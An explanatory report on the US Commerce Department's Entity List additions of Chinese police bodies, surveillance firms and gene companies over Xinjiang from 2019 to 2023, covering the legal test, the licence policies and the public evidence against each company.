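# US Entity List additions over surveillance in Xinjiang, 2020–2023

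## How an Entity List listing works, and the first Xinjiang listings of October 2019

The Entity List is a register of foreign companies, institutes, government offices and individuals. Exporting American goods, software or technology to anyone on it requires a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, keeps the list and publishes it as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese police bodies and technology companies over the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, in north-west China. Between 2020 and 2023 it added more organisations for the same reason, including a national police laboratory, makers of face recognition software and gene-analysis companies.

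The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). In August 2008, a new rule widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an express right to ask for removal (Bureau of Industry and Security 2008). The wider grounds later made the Xinjiang listings possible, because an organisation can now go on the list for acting against US foreign policy interests, even if it has no link to weapons.

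### The legal test and the committee

Under section 744.11(b) of the EAR, BIS may list an organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. It may also list those who act on the organisation's behalf. Officials must be able to state their grounds, but those grounds can fall short of the proof a court would require. The conduct need not involve American goods, so BIS could list a camera maker that had never bought a US part.

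The current text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* also gives five examples of such activities: supporting terrorism, helping the armed forces of states that sponsor it, trading in conventional weapons, obstructing US checks on where goods end up, and conduct that risks a breach of the EAR. A government's policing of its own population is not among them. But the examples are only illustrative, and the 2019 listings had to rely on the general phrase "foreign policy interests". BIS did not add the protection of human rights to the section as one of those interests until 2023.

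The End-User Review Committee applies the test. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless all members agree to wait. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry, so a single agency can block a removal.

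An agency that disagrees with a decision can appeal it to a higher interagency body, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The two higher bodies do not need unanimity, so a removal can go through despite one department's veto if another department appeals far enough.

US law exempts Entity List rules from the usual requirement for notice and public comment. The October 2019 listings took effect on the day they were published, though goods already on their way to a port of export could continue. A listed organisation can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair in English, with supporting documents. The listing stays in force while the committee considers the request, and its decision cannot be appealed under the EAR. The current section 744.11 allows removal if an organisation has stopped the activities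 in question and is unlikely to resume them, or if it no longer poses a significant risk.

### What a listing does and does not do

For the Xinjiang entries, the licence requirement applies to every item "subject to the EAR", which covers far more than advanced technology. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, each with a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Almost everything else under its authority falls into a residual class, EAR99, which includes ordinary goods such as office furniture. An American company can usually ship EAR99 goods to a Chinese customer without a licence, but it needs one if the customer is on the Entity List. The exceptions that let exporters ship some controlled goods, such as replacement parts, without a licence also no longer apply.

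The licence requirement applies whenever the listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the final consignee or the end user. A seller therefore still needs a licence when it sells through an unlisted dealer if the goods are going to the listed organisation. Published software and published research are not subject to the EAR, so a listed face recognition company can still download open-source code and read American papers, which are valuable to a company of that kind.

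The Entity List is less severe than the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, though people often confuse the two. *BIS Adds 11 Chinese Companies to Entity List*, a July 2020 note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that a Treasury designation freezes the party's assets held by Americans and bars Americans from dealing with it directly or indirectly. The ban also covers any company of which the party owns at least half.

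According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) FAQs, American companies may still deal with a party on the Entity List, although BIS regards every such deal as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks. They may buy from the party, since BIS has no authority over imports. A bank may send it money as long as the payment does not knowingly finance an unlawful export. The Entity List therefore restricted what the camera maker Hikvision could receive after October 2019. It did not stop Hikvision from selling to American shops, though other US laws might.

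### Foreign-made goods and subsidiaries

The effect of a listing depends partly on which foreign-made goods it covers. American-made goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, so a German dealer who resells a US microscope to a listed Chinese laboratory needs a US licence. A product made abroad with American parts usually comes under the EAR as a whole if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* puts that share at 25 per cent for China. For a few sensitive products there is no minimum share.

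The threshold counts only controlled US content, meaning content that would need a licence for the country of destination, according to JD Supra's *Hua Wait a Minute*, a commentary on the listing of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. For example, if a Japanese camera worth $1,000 contains $300 of American chips that need a licence for China, its US share is 30 per cent and it falls under the EAR. If the chips need no licence, they don't count, and the manufacturer can ship the camera to a listed police bureau without US permission. When the commentary appeared, BIS had issued no guidance on whether a listing changes which content counts.

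The EAR's foreign-direct-product rules can also cover goods with no American parts. They apply to certain items that a foreign factory makes with specified US technology or software, or with major equipment that itself derives from such technology. BIS attaches one version of the rule to individual entries by footnote. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added this footnote to the entries of 28 Chinese organisations already on the list (a different 28 from those of 2019). Six of them had been listed over Xinjiang: SenseTime, Megvii, Dahua, iFlytek and Yitu in 2019, and Intellifusion in 2020. Hikvision was not among the 28. The aim was to slow Chinese supercomputing and advanced computing, and surveillance was not among the reasons for the footnote. However, a chip from a foreign foundry that relies on American design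 software could now need a US licence before it reached any of the six.

In 2020–2023, a listing generally did not cover a company's subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated parents, subsidiaries and sister companies as "legally distinct" from the listed company, so the licence requirement did not automatically apply to them. It did apply to branches and operating divisions, which were not legally distinct. An unlisted affiliate that bought goods as a front for its listed parent would probably break the law, and BIS urged exporters to check for this. An exporter who had checked could lawfully supply a listed company's genuine subsidiary. To cover that subsidiary, the committee had to list it by name. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a 2025 rule that extends listings to certain affiliates.

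### The listings of October 2019

Xinjiang is home to Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From about 2017 the authorities there held many of them in camps without trial. Outside estimates commonly put the number at a million or more. The police also built a dense surveillance system of checkpoints, face recognition cameras, phone searches and mass collection of biometric data. A police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combined records on residents and flagged people for investigation. The Chinese government described the camps as vocational training centres and the campaign as a response to terrorism and religious extremism. The United Nations human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity, a finding that Beijing rejected.

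The US announced its first Entity List additions over Xinjiang on 7 October 2019, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), and the rule took effect on 9 October. Twenty of the 28 entries were police bodies: the region's Public Security Bureau, eighteen municipal and county bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras; SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop face recognition; iFlytek works on speech recognition and Xiamen Meiya Pico on digital forensics; the eighth was Yixin Science and Technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the police were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies were "enabling"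 them. The rule gave the same one-sentence justification for all 28, tying them to a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance". BIS did not publish what each company had sold, to which bureau, or how the police used it. The committee may well have had such facts, since the legal test requires them, but nobody outside government could check them from the rule.

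### The licence policy, and an example

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. The October 2019 rule set a presumption of denial for most goods, which means BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. A small group of goods received case-by-case review without that presumption. The June and July 2020 rules for the next Xinjiang listings repeated this policy.

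Eight codes on the Commerce Control List make up most of the group that gets case-by-case review. Codes 1A004.c and 1A004.d cover detectors for nuclear, biological and chemical agents and for traces of explosives. Code 1A995 covers less sensitive protective and detection gear, 1A999.a covers radiation meters, and 2A983 covers automated explosives detectors. Codes 1D003, 2D983 and 2E983 cover related software and technology. Case-by-case review also applies to some EAR99 goods that protect against chemical or biological agents, if they are medical products or consumer goods in retail packaging or for personal use. Most of this equipment is meant to keep people safe, but an explosives scanner at a Xinjiang checkpoint would also be useful to the police bureaus on the list, and the policy lets officials refuse a licence for one.

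On 22 July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, BIS extended case-by-case review to goods "necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). The change applied to the eleven organisations BIS listed that day and to the 37 it had listed over Xinjiang in October 2019 and June 2020.

Suppose an American supplier wants to sell a DNA sequencer to a listed Chinese police laboratory for criminal casework. The machine is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. Because the laboratory is the end user, the supplier needs a licence even for an ordinary machine, and no licence exception is available. An ordinary laboratory sequencer falls under none of the eight codes, and casework has nothing to do with infectious disease, so the application faces a presumption of denial.

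In the autumn of 2020, the same laboratory orders test kits for an infectious disease. The supplier again needs a licence, but officials now look at the facts without presuming an answer. They can ask who will use the kits and whether the quantity makes sense, and they can approve the sale on conditions or refuse it. If the supplier had applied in early July 2020, before the change, officials would have applied the presumption of denial unless the kits fitted the narrower clause on protective medical products.

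An order for the sequencer itself, said to be for tracking a virus, would be harder to judge. The supplier could argue for case-by-case review, because the wording covers what is necessary for work on disease, whatever the type of machine. The July 2020 rule does not define "necessary". The same sequencer may well be able to read both viral genomes and human DNA, so the licensing officer would have to decide how far to trust the laboratory's stated purpose.

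## May to July 2020: a police forensic institute, face recognition companies and two gene-analysis companies

On Friday 22 May 2020, BIS announced 33 more additions to the Entity List, according to *China Entity List designations* (2020), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One press release named nine organisations over Xinjiang, and another named 24 on other grounds, mostly military. Both sets of additions took effect on 5 June, which gave exporters two weeks' notice in which they could still ship under the old rules, compared with two days in October 2019.

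### Qihoo 360 and the military group

The best-known company listed that day was Qihoo 360, which makes antivirus software and a web browser. It was in the other group, though people often say that BIS listed it over Xinjiang. The confusion is understandable because the press covered both groups together. The headline of Liao (2020), *Qihoo, NetPosa and Other Chinese Firms Give US Sanctions the Brush-Off*, includes a company from each group.

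The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) lists two Qihoo 360 companies, one in China and one registered in the Cayman Islands, because the End-User Review Committee found that they posed a "significant risk" of becoming involved in procurement for military end-use in China. The committee made the same finding about three companies in the CloudMinds robotics group and a research institute. BIS did not accuse Qihoo 360 of having already bought anything for the army. Ten of the other organisations in the rule had ties to the complex that develops China's nuclear weapons.

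All 24 faced a presumption of denial on licence applications for every item, while the Xinjiang entries had case-by-case review for explosives detectors and protective gear.

Qihoo 360 accused the Commerce Department of "politicizing business and scientific and technological research", according to 660 CityNews' *Chinese tech giant criticizes US for ‘politicizing business’* (2020). Liao reported that the company also said it held the rights to its own technology and that the listing might slow its expansion but would not affect daily business.

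The Defense Department keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Biometric Update's *US goes deeper with list of Chinese tech firms* reported Qihoo 360's addition in October 2022, and the company was still on the list in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases the listing on the company's affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Ministry of State Security, not on Xinjiang. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has generally been unable to sign or renew contracts with companies on its list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026).

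### The nine Xinjiang entries: "engaging in" and "enabling"

The nine entities were the Institute of Forensic Science of China's Ministry of Public Security, the textile maker Aksu Huafu and seven technology companies: CloudWalk, Intellifusion, IS'Vision, NetPosa, its subsidiary SenseNets, FiberHome, and its subsidiary Nanjing FiberHome StarrySky. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) said the institute and the textile maker were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests, and the seven technology companies were "enabling" such activities.

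The first word describes an organisation's own conduct, such as using forced labour, and the second describes giving someone else the means, such as selling software to the police. BIS did not say whether an enabler had to know how its customer would use the product. The distinction had no practical effect, since BIS applied the same licence requirement and review policy to all nine.

As in 2019, BIS justified all the additions in a single sentence, this time adding forced labour to the abuses it named. It did not specify which organisations were involved in which abuses. Forced labour presumably refers to Aksu Huafu, and surveillance to the technology companies. The forensic institute's role is harder to infer because the rule never mentions DNA. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses* calls all nine "complicit" but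 adds nothing else about the institute's role.

Three of the nine entries include an address in Xinjiang: Aksu Huafu's mill, a NetPosa office in Urumqi, the regional capital, and, for the forensic institute, the police bureau of the small city of Tumushuk. The same rule added full company names to the 2019 entries for Hikvision and SenseTime, which helped exporters identify the exact legal entity they were dealing with.

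Aksu Huafu replied that the decision "recklessly disregards facts" and that Chinese suppliers could replace any American materials, according to the Inquirer's *China demands US withdraw sanctions on tech suppliers* (2020). Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian urged Washington to revoke the listings and "stop interfering in China's internal affairs".

### Face recognition that sorts by ethnicity

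Face recognition software first finds a face in the camera image and adjusts it to a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce nearly the same list for two photographs of the same person. To identify someone, the software compares that list with lists made from identity photographs and reports the closest match if it is close enough.

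To sort people by ethnicity, the developer also labels a large set of faces as, say, "Uyghur" or "not Uyghur" and trains a model to predict the label. The software can then flag people it cannot identify.

How often such a flag is wrong depends heavily on where the cameras are. Suppose the software correctly labels 95 per cent of Uyghurs and 95 per cent of other people. In an eastern Chinese city where cameras record 10,000 people a day, 100 of them Uyghur, it flags 95 Uyghurs and 495 other people, so more than four in five flags are wrong. In a Xinjiang city where half the passers-by are Uyghur, 95 per cent of flags are right. This makes the product much more usable in Xinjiang, although there it singles out a large part of the population by ethnicity.

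The public evidence is strongest for CloudWalk, a Guangzhou company that also supplies major Chinese banks. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that CloudWalk's website had described a system that would alert the police if several Uyghurs appeared within weeks in a neighbourhood where only one had lived before. In December 2021, after the listing, the US Treasury alleged in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* that CloudWalk had developed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and to warn the authorities when too many people gathered in one place. Neither account identifies a police bureau in Xinjiang that bought such a system or shows how widely the police used it.

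According to Liao, CloudWalk said in May 2020 that it was sad about the listing but had prepared for it, and that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and followed strict ethical standards. The Inquirer reported that the company also called the listing "unfair treatment" that would hurt American companies. CloudWalk did not address ethnic recognition in either remark.

Outsiders have much less evidence against Intellifusion and IS'Vision, little more than the word "enabling". TechNode's *US adds dozens of Chinese firms to trade blacklist* (2020) describes Intellifusion as a maker of AI chips. Intellifusion's Entity List address is in Shenzhen and IS'Vision's are in Shanghai, both thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang. The Treasury did not include either company among its eight in 2021.

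### The SenseNets database

In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher who co-founded the non-profit GDI Foundation, found a SenseNets database on the internet that anyone could read, change or delete without a password. It held records on more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang: names, birth dates, identity card numbers, addresses, employers and the places where trackers had recently detected them. Gevers thought the trackers were probably cameras with face recognition, according to Dawn's *Exposed Chinese database shows depth of surveillance in Xinjiang* (2019).

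In 24 hours the system logged about 6.7 million locations, or two to three per person. The places had labels such as "mosque", "hotel" and "internet cafe", according to the South China Morning Post's *China data leak exposes vast hi-tech surveillance operation in Xinjiang*. A system like this links each sighting to an identity number to build a history of a person's movements. The police could search these histories for people who often visit a mosque.

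Gevers also published the ethnic make-up of the records, which were 54.9 per cent Han Chinese, 28.3 per cent Uyghur and 8.3 per cent Kazakh. Uyghurs are about 45 per cent of Xinjiang's population, so the database contained fewer of them than a random sample would. It probably covered everyone who passed the cameras in certain places, perhaps cities with many Han residents, rather than only Muslims. The leak alone therefore cannot show ethnic targeting, though the database could still harm Uyghurs, since the authorities could treat a visit to a mosque as a warning sign.

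Gevers told AFP that SenseNets had "absolutely no clue about network security", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China data leak exposes mass surveillance across Muslim Xinjiang* (2019). SenseNets did not reply to the warning but closed the database. A person who answered its phone declined to comment to reporters.

The US Treasury later gave the same figure of 2.5 million people and said that the database combined GPS tracking with sensitive personal information. The Treasury may have taken this from the leak, so its statement is weak as independent confirmation. The evidence on SenseNets is still unusually good because it comes from the company's working data rather than from advertising.

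NetPosa, a video surveillance company in Beijing, owned most of SenseNets. In February 2019 NetPosa's website listed offices in Boston and Santa Clara, and the company had bought a stake in Knightscope, an American maker of security robots, according to Dawn. The chip maker Intel had once held 4.4 per cent of NetPosa but told the company in 2015 that it planned to sell its stake.

Liao reported that, after the listing, NetPosa said it did not operate in the United States, had no plans to, and expected no effect on its business. It may have closed its American offices by then. NetPosa also said it was trying to buy more Chinese-made parts. Its shares rose 10 per cent, the daily maximum, on the first trading day after the announcement.

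### Software that searches phones

The evidence on FiberHome, a telecoms equipment group from Wuhan, concerns an Android app called BXAQ or Fengcai. Border officers installed the app on the phones of travellers entering Xinjiang from Kyrgyzstan. Ruhr University Bochum's *Operation Honey Bee* recounts that several newspapers and broadcasters investigated it together in 2019 and that IT security researchers examined the code. Motherboard named StarrySky, a partly state-owned subsidiary of FiberHome, as the developer. The company did not respond to Motherboard's request for comment.

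The app copies the phone's text messages, call records, contacts and calendar entries, and makes a report for the officer. It also checks the phone's files against a list of more than 73,000 items. According to SBS, the list contains only the size of each wanted file and an identifying code.

Software computes such a signature, usually called a hash, from the contents of the file. Identical files give the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. The app can therefore recognise an exact copy of a banned document within moments, whatever its name, but it will miss an edited copy. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so a person who obtains the list still cannot read the banned documents.

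Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, compared the hashes with those of known files and identified about 1,400, roughly 2 per cent of the list. Outsiders do not know what the rest are. Some of the identified files were ones that border guards in any country might look for, such as Islamic State recruitment leaflets and bomb-making instructions. Others were parts of the Quran, pages of an Arabic dictionary, material about the Dalai Lama and a song by a Japanese grindcore band, according to The Hacker News (2019).

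In *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ”* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 classed the app's data collection as proven and its similarities to two other apps as assumed. Those were JingWang, which police put on Uyghurs' phones, and the app for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It remained unclear whether BXAQ had a back door for running other code. In most cases officers removed the app before returning the phone, so it seems to have been a tool for a single search rather than lasting surveillance.

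This evidence ties StarrySky to police work in Xinjiang, but mainly to searches of foreigners, whereas the rule concerns the treatment of local Muslims. On residents' phones the police typically used JingWang, which searches for some of the same files as BXAQ and which Motherboard had covered earlier. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) found over 1,000 different files from a police master list on the phones of about 1,400 people in Urumqi. About 57 per cent of those files appeared to be common Islamic religious material, including readings from the Quran. The harm in Urumqi came from what the police put on the list, since the method itself is neutral and some countries use it to find child abuse images.

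### The forensic institute's work on DNA

The Institute of Forensic Science is a national laboratory in Beijing, and much of its work is ordinary criminal casework. It drew attention abroad for its research into inferring an unknown person's ancestry, and then their facial appearance, from a DNA sample.

Ancestry inference uses genetic variants that are more common in one population than in another. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 80 per cent in population A and 40 per cent in population B. Someone in A is then four times as likely as someone in B to have inherited it from both parents (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, against 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). For a person who inherited ten such independent variants from both parents, the combined ratio is about a million to one. Real results are less clear-cut, because some of a person's variants are more common in the other population and many people have mixed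 ancestry. Uyghurs have both East Asian and western Eurasian ancestry, which makes them relatively easy to tell from Han Chinese.

In 2016 scientists from the institute published a panel of 74 genetic variants for distinguishing the populations of East Asia. Their co-authors included Kenneth Kidd, a geneticist at Yale University. The New York Times reported in February 2019 that Kidd had given the institute DNA samples from many parts of the world, and that the Chinese police used equipment from the American company Thermo Fisher. Kidd said he had believed that the Chinese scientists followed the normal rules on consent. Thermo Fisher announced that it would stop selling its human identification equipment in Xinjiang. The Entity List restrictions also applied to a laboratory in Beijing, which Thermo Fisher's announcement had not covered.

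Predicting a face from DNA is much harder. In a 2019 paper in the journal *Human Genetics*, Caixia Li of the institute and colleagues took 3D images of 612 people of mixed Eurasian ancestry, marked 17 points on each face and measured the 136 distances between them. They tested 125 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to face shape. Eight showed a significant association, and together these explained at most 6.5 per cent of the variation in any one measurement. That is too little to draw a recognisable portrait, but it might help the police narrow a search, especially in combination with ancestry, sex and age.

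The more serious objection was to how the scientists got the blood. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that officials had collected samples for face prediction from hundreds of Uyghurs in Tumxuk, another spelling of Tumushuk. The city's police bureau appears in the institute's Entity List entry from six months later, so the committee probably had this research in mind. Two of the scientists, Kun Tang and Fan Liu, had links to the Max Planck Society in Germany and Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

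Scientists normally require that people be free to refuse to give samples. In Xinjiang the authorities were already taking DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and voice samples from all residents aged 12 to 65, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF 2019). A signed consent form is little evidence that someone was free to refuse if they had reason to fear the police. *Human Genetics* retracted the face paper in 2021 over doubts about its ethical procedures. In February 2024, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers by Chinese research groups over similar doubts about consent.

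Ancestry tests are standard forensic research, and police laboratories in Europe and the United States have also studied face prediction. These facts support a defense of the institute's methods, but they do not answer the stronger complaint, which is about samples from people under mass detention and surveillance.

### Two BGI companies in July 2020

Genetic analysis became an explicit ground for listing on 22 July 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added eleven more companies. It listed nine for using the forced labour of Muslim minorities. The other two, Xinjiang Silk Road BGI and Beijing Liuhe BGI, belonged to BGI Group, a large Chinese gene-sequencing company. BIS said they were "conducting genetic analyses used to further the repression of Muslim minority groups". This explanation was more specific than the one in the June rule, but BIS again did not say what the analyses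 were or who had ordered them.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross spoke of "abusive DNA collection and analysis schemes" in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Adds Eleven Chinese Entities Implicated in Human Rights Abuses*. Reporters had already linked BGI to such work. The company had announced plans for a gene bank and a "judicial collaboration" centre in Xinjiang, according to Axios' *U.S. blacklists Chinese companies tied to Xinjiang gene bank project*. Axios had also reported that Beijing Liuhe took part in genetic sequencing there.

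BGI Group (2020) denied providing gene technology for the surveillance of Uyghurs. It said it had set up the Xinjiang company in November 2016 and that the company had "not carried out actual business so far". It also said that Beijing Liuhe sold Sanger sequencing to scientists doing basic research, and that BGI could not see how this related to the allegations.

The reporting on the Xinjiang company and BGI's reply can both be true, because a group can announce a gene bank, register a company to run it and then never start work. But if BGI is right that the company had no business, BIS was wrong to say it was conducting genetic analyses. BIS could have listed the company for a "significant risk" of future involvement, as it did with Qihoo 360, but it instead alleged present conduct and did not publish the evidence.

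BGI's answer on Beijing Liuhe is less convincing, because the service it described does not rule out police work. Sanger sequencing is an older method that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. Laboratories everywhere use it for routine research, but the same type of machine can also measure the short repeated sequences that make up a police DNA profile. BGI did not name its customers, and "researchers and scientists" could include those who work for the police. This does not prove that Beijing Liuhe did police work.

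The two listings did not apply to most of BGI. Other BGI companies, as legally distinct entities, could still buy American equipment until BIS listed more of them in 2023, and BGI could keep selling coronavirus tests to the United States.

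## December 2020 to March 2023: data systems, cameras and more gene companies

Between December 2020 and March 2023, BIS issued five rules that added more police suppliers and gene companies to the Entity List. The first did not mention Xinjiang, and some later ones cited repression there alongside other charges, such as supplying Iran. The table shows which goods BIS would consider licensing for each group, case by case. For all other goods, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence.

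| In force from | Added over surveillance or genetic data | Goods with case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2020 | AGCU Scientech, China National Scientific Instruments and Materials, DJI, Kuang-Chi | Infectious disease |
| 12 July 2021 | Thirteen suppliers of surveillance systems | Infectious disease; protective and detection gear |
| 12 July 2021 | Suzhou Keda | None |
| 16 December 2022 | Tiandy | None |
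| 2 March 2023 | Three BGI companies | Infectious disease; protective and detection gear |
| 28 March 2023 | Five Hikvision subsidiaries | None |

### December 2020: abuses "within China"

The December 2020 rule added 77 organisations, most of them over military matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a human rights reason for only four. It said they had "enabled wide-scale human rights abuses within China" through abusive genetic work or high-technology surveillance, "and/or" had helped China to export items that "aid repressive regimes around the world". BIS did not say which reason applied to which company, so one of the four could be on the list only for its exports.

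The most detailed public evidence concerns AGCU Scientech, which makes DNA testing kits. According to *Inside China's DNA dragnet*, a June 2020 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the Ministry of Public Security invited AGCU's founder, Zheng Weiguo, to help develop the national police DNA database in 2004. AGCU later applied for patents jointly with police bureaus across China.

Those patents concern kits that read short repeated sequences on the Y chromosome. A father passes these to his son almost unchanged, so all the men in a paternal line have nearly the same profile. When the police find a man's DNA at a crime scene, they can search a database for his profile and may find a relative as distant as a third cousin. They can then use family trees to identify the other men in that line and test them one by one. In Henan province, the police sampled 5.3 million men, about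 a tenth of the male population, and through these paternal links covered 98.71 per cent of men.

ASPI estimated that the police had sought samples from 35 to 70 million men and boys across China since late 2017. The estimate is strong evidence of mass collection, but it doesn't tie AGCU to Xinjiang. The authorities there had already sampled nearly the whole population, so they had less need to trace a man through his relatives. The words "within China" fit AGCU better than a charge about Xinjiang would have. *Written Testimony of Maya Mitalipova*, which the geneticist gave to Congress in 2024, also names AGCU, but the passage follows ASPI's wording so closely that it adds no independent support.

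The listing probably hurt AGCU's sales of American DNA sequencers. In 2018 AGCU had signed an exclusive agreement with the American company Verogen to sell Illumina sequencers in China. After the listing, each machine from the United States needed a licence.

DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, has a more direct link to Xinjiang. Tech Brew (2020) cited a Bloomberg Businessweek report that DJI had provided drones to the Chinese government to monitor detention camps there. A year after the listing, the US Treasury said that DJI had supplied drones to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which used them to watch Uyghurs. The Treasury published no documents with this statement.

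DJI first said only that it was "disappointed" and that Americans could still buy its products. Four days after the listing, it added that it had "done nothing to justify being placed on the Entity List", according to DroneDJ's *DJI responds (again) to Entity List status* (2020). Neither statement mentioned Xinjiang or the police. DroneDJ suggested that this was because a Chinese company that denies taking part in abuses in Xinjiang implies that abuses are happening there, which Beijing would not welcome. DJI's silence is therefore weak evidence for or against its involvement in abuses.

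Almost no public evidence links the other two companies to the region. China National Scientific Instruments and Materials is a state-owned trader in laboratory equipment, so the genetic charge may refer to it. Kuang-Chi works on aerospace, "smart city" systems and artificial materials with unusual electromagnetic properties, according to Synergia Foundation's *China* (2018). In July 2021 BIS removed another company, Guangqi Science, from Kuang-Chi's entry, where it had been listed as an alias. BIS said the change reflected the group's correct structure. Until then, exporters had also needed a licence to supply Guangqi Science.

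### July 2021: the builders of the police data system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed five organisations over forced labour in June 2021. On 12 July it returned to surveillance cases, adding fourteen organisations for "enabling" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests, and this time it named Xinjiang. Five of the fourteen have "Xinjiang" or "Urumqi" in their names. BIS had moved from well-known national brands towards the local contractors who install and run surveillance systems.

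Several of them had worked on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch studied the mobile app that connects police and other officials to the platform. It found that they use the app to enter personal details, down to a person's height and the colour of their car, and to report behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious. The platform also sends them the names of people to investigate.

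The platform combines these entries with data from checkpoints, cameras and other records, and links them through identity numbers. Many of its rules seem simple. If a car's driver is not its registered owner, for example, the platform can alert an officer to find out why. Unusually high electricity use can also prompt a visit. The officer questions the person and adds the answers to the record. The system depends on complete data and enough police to follow up the alerts, but does not need advanced AI.

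An alert could lead to detention. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and decided to send them to "political education" camps. The platform largely determined whose cases the officials reviewed.

According to the US Treasury, Leon Technology, a company from Urumqi, was one of the "key companies" that helped build the platform. *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*, an article by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, also links Leon to the region's small street-corner police stations and to a county project it shared with the camera maker Dahua. Under one such contract described in the article, Dahua agreed to build a $686 million surveillance system in Yarkant County within a year, run it for nine more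 years and then hand it to the authorities. A company with such a contract needs spare parts and software updates for a decade, so an Entity List addition can still affect it after the cameras are installed.

Leon also had plans abroad. In 2017 a spokesperson described security in Xinjiang as a market with "huge and unlimited potential", arguing that 60 per cent of the world's Muslims live in countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes. The China Project's *Xinjiang and the global rise of mass surveillance* reports that Leon had opened a Saudi branch by 2019 and in 2021 won two Saudi contracts worth about $5.8 million.

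The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology is a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state defence electronics company behind the platform. Another of the fourteen, Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, belongs to the same group, and Chinese procurement notices named it as the platform's supplier. Xinjiang Tangli began in 2017 as a joint venture between Leon and the face recognition company SenseTime. The Financial Times reported that SenseTime sold its 51 per cent stake in 2019.

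DeepGlint, listed in the rule under its Chinese name, Beijing Geling Shentong, develops face recognition and other video analysis software. BIS did not say what DeepGlint had supplied in Xinjiang, or to whom, and there is much less public evidence than for Leon.

Suzhou Keda, which makes video conferencing and surveillance equipment, received harsher terms than the other thirteen because of its "additional relationship with military end-users". BIS would presume denial of a licence to supply Keda even with explosives detectors or infectious disease tests, for which the other thirteen get a milder review. None of the fourteen can use licence exceptions. BIS also listed Keda under five other countries, including the Netherlands and South Korea, so that exporters would check orders from its addresses there.

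### The Treasury's investment ban

The Entity List does not bar anyone from buying a company's shares. DeepGlint floated on the Shanghai stock exchange in March 2022, eight months after BIS added it to the list.

On 16 December 2021 the Treasury used its separate power over investment to name eight Chinese technology companies under an executive order that bars Americans from buying or selling certain publicly traded securities connected with them. The Entity List instead restricts the supply of American goods to a company. The investment ban does not freeze assets or stop Americans from buying the companies' products, and it has little immediate effect on a company with no traded shares, such as DJI.

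All eight were already on the Entity List: CloudWalk, Dawning, DJI, Leon, Megvii, Meiya Pico, NetPosa and Yitu. SenseTime and Hikvision were also on the Entity List, and the government had placed them under the investment ban earlier that year. SenseTime had to postpone its Hong Kong flotation that December but completed it later that month without American investors.

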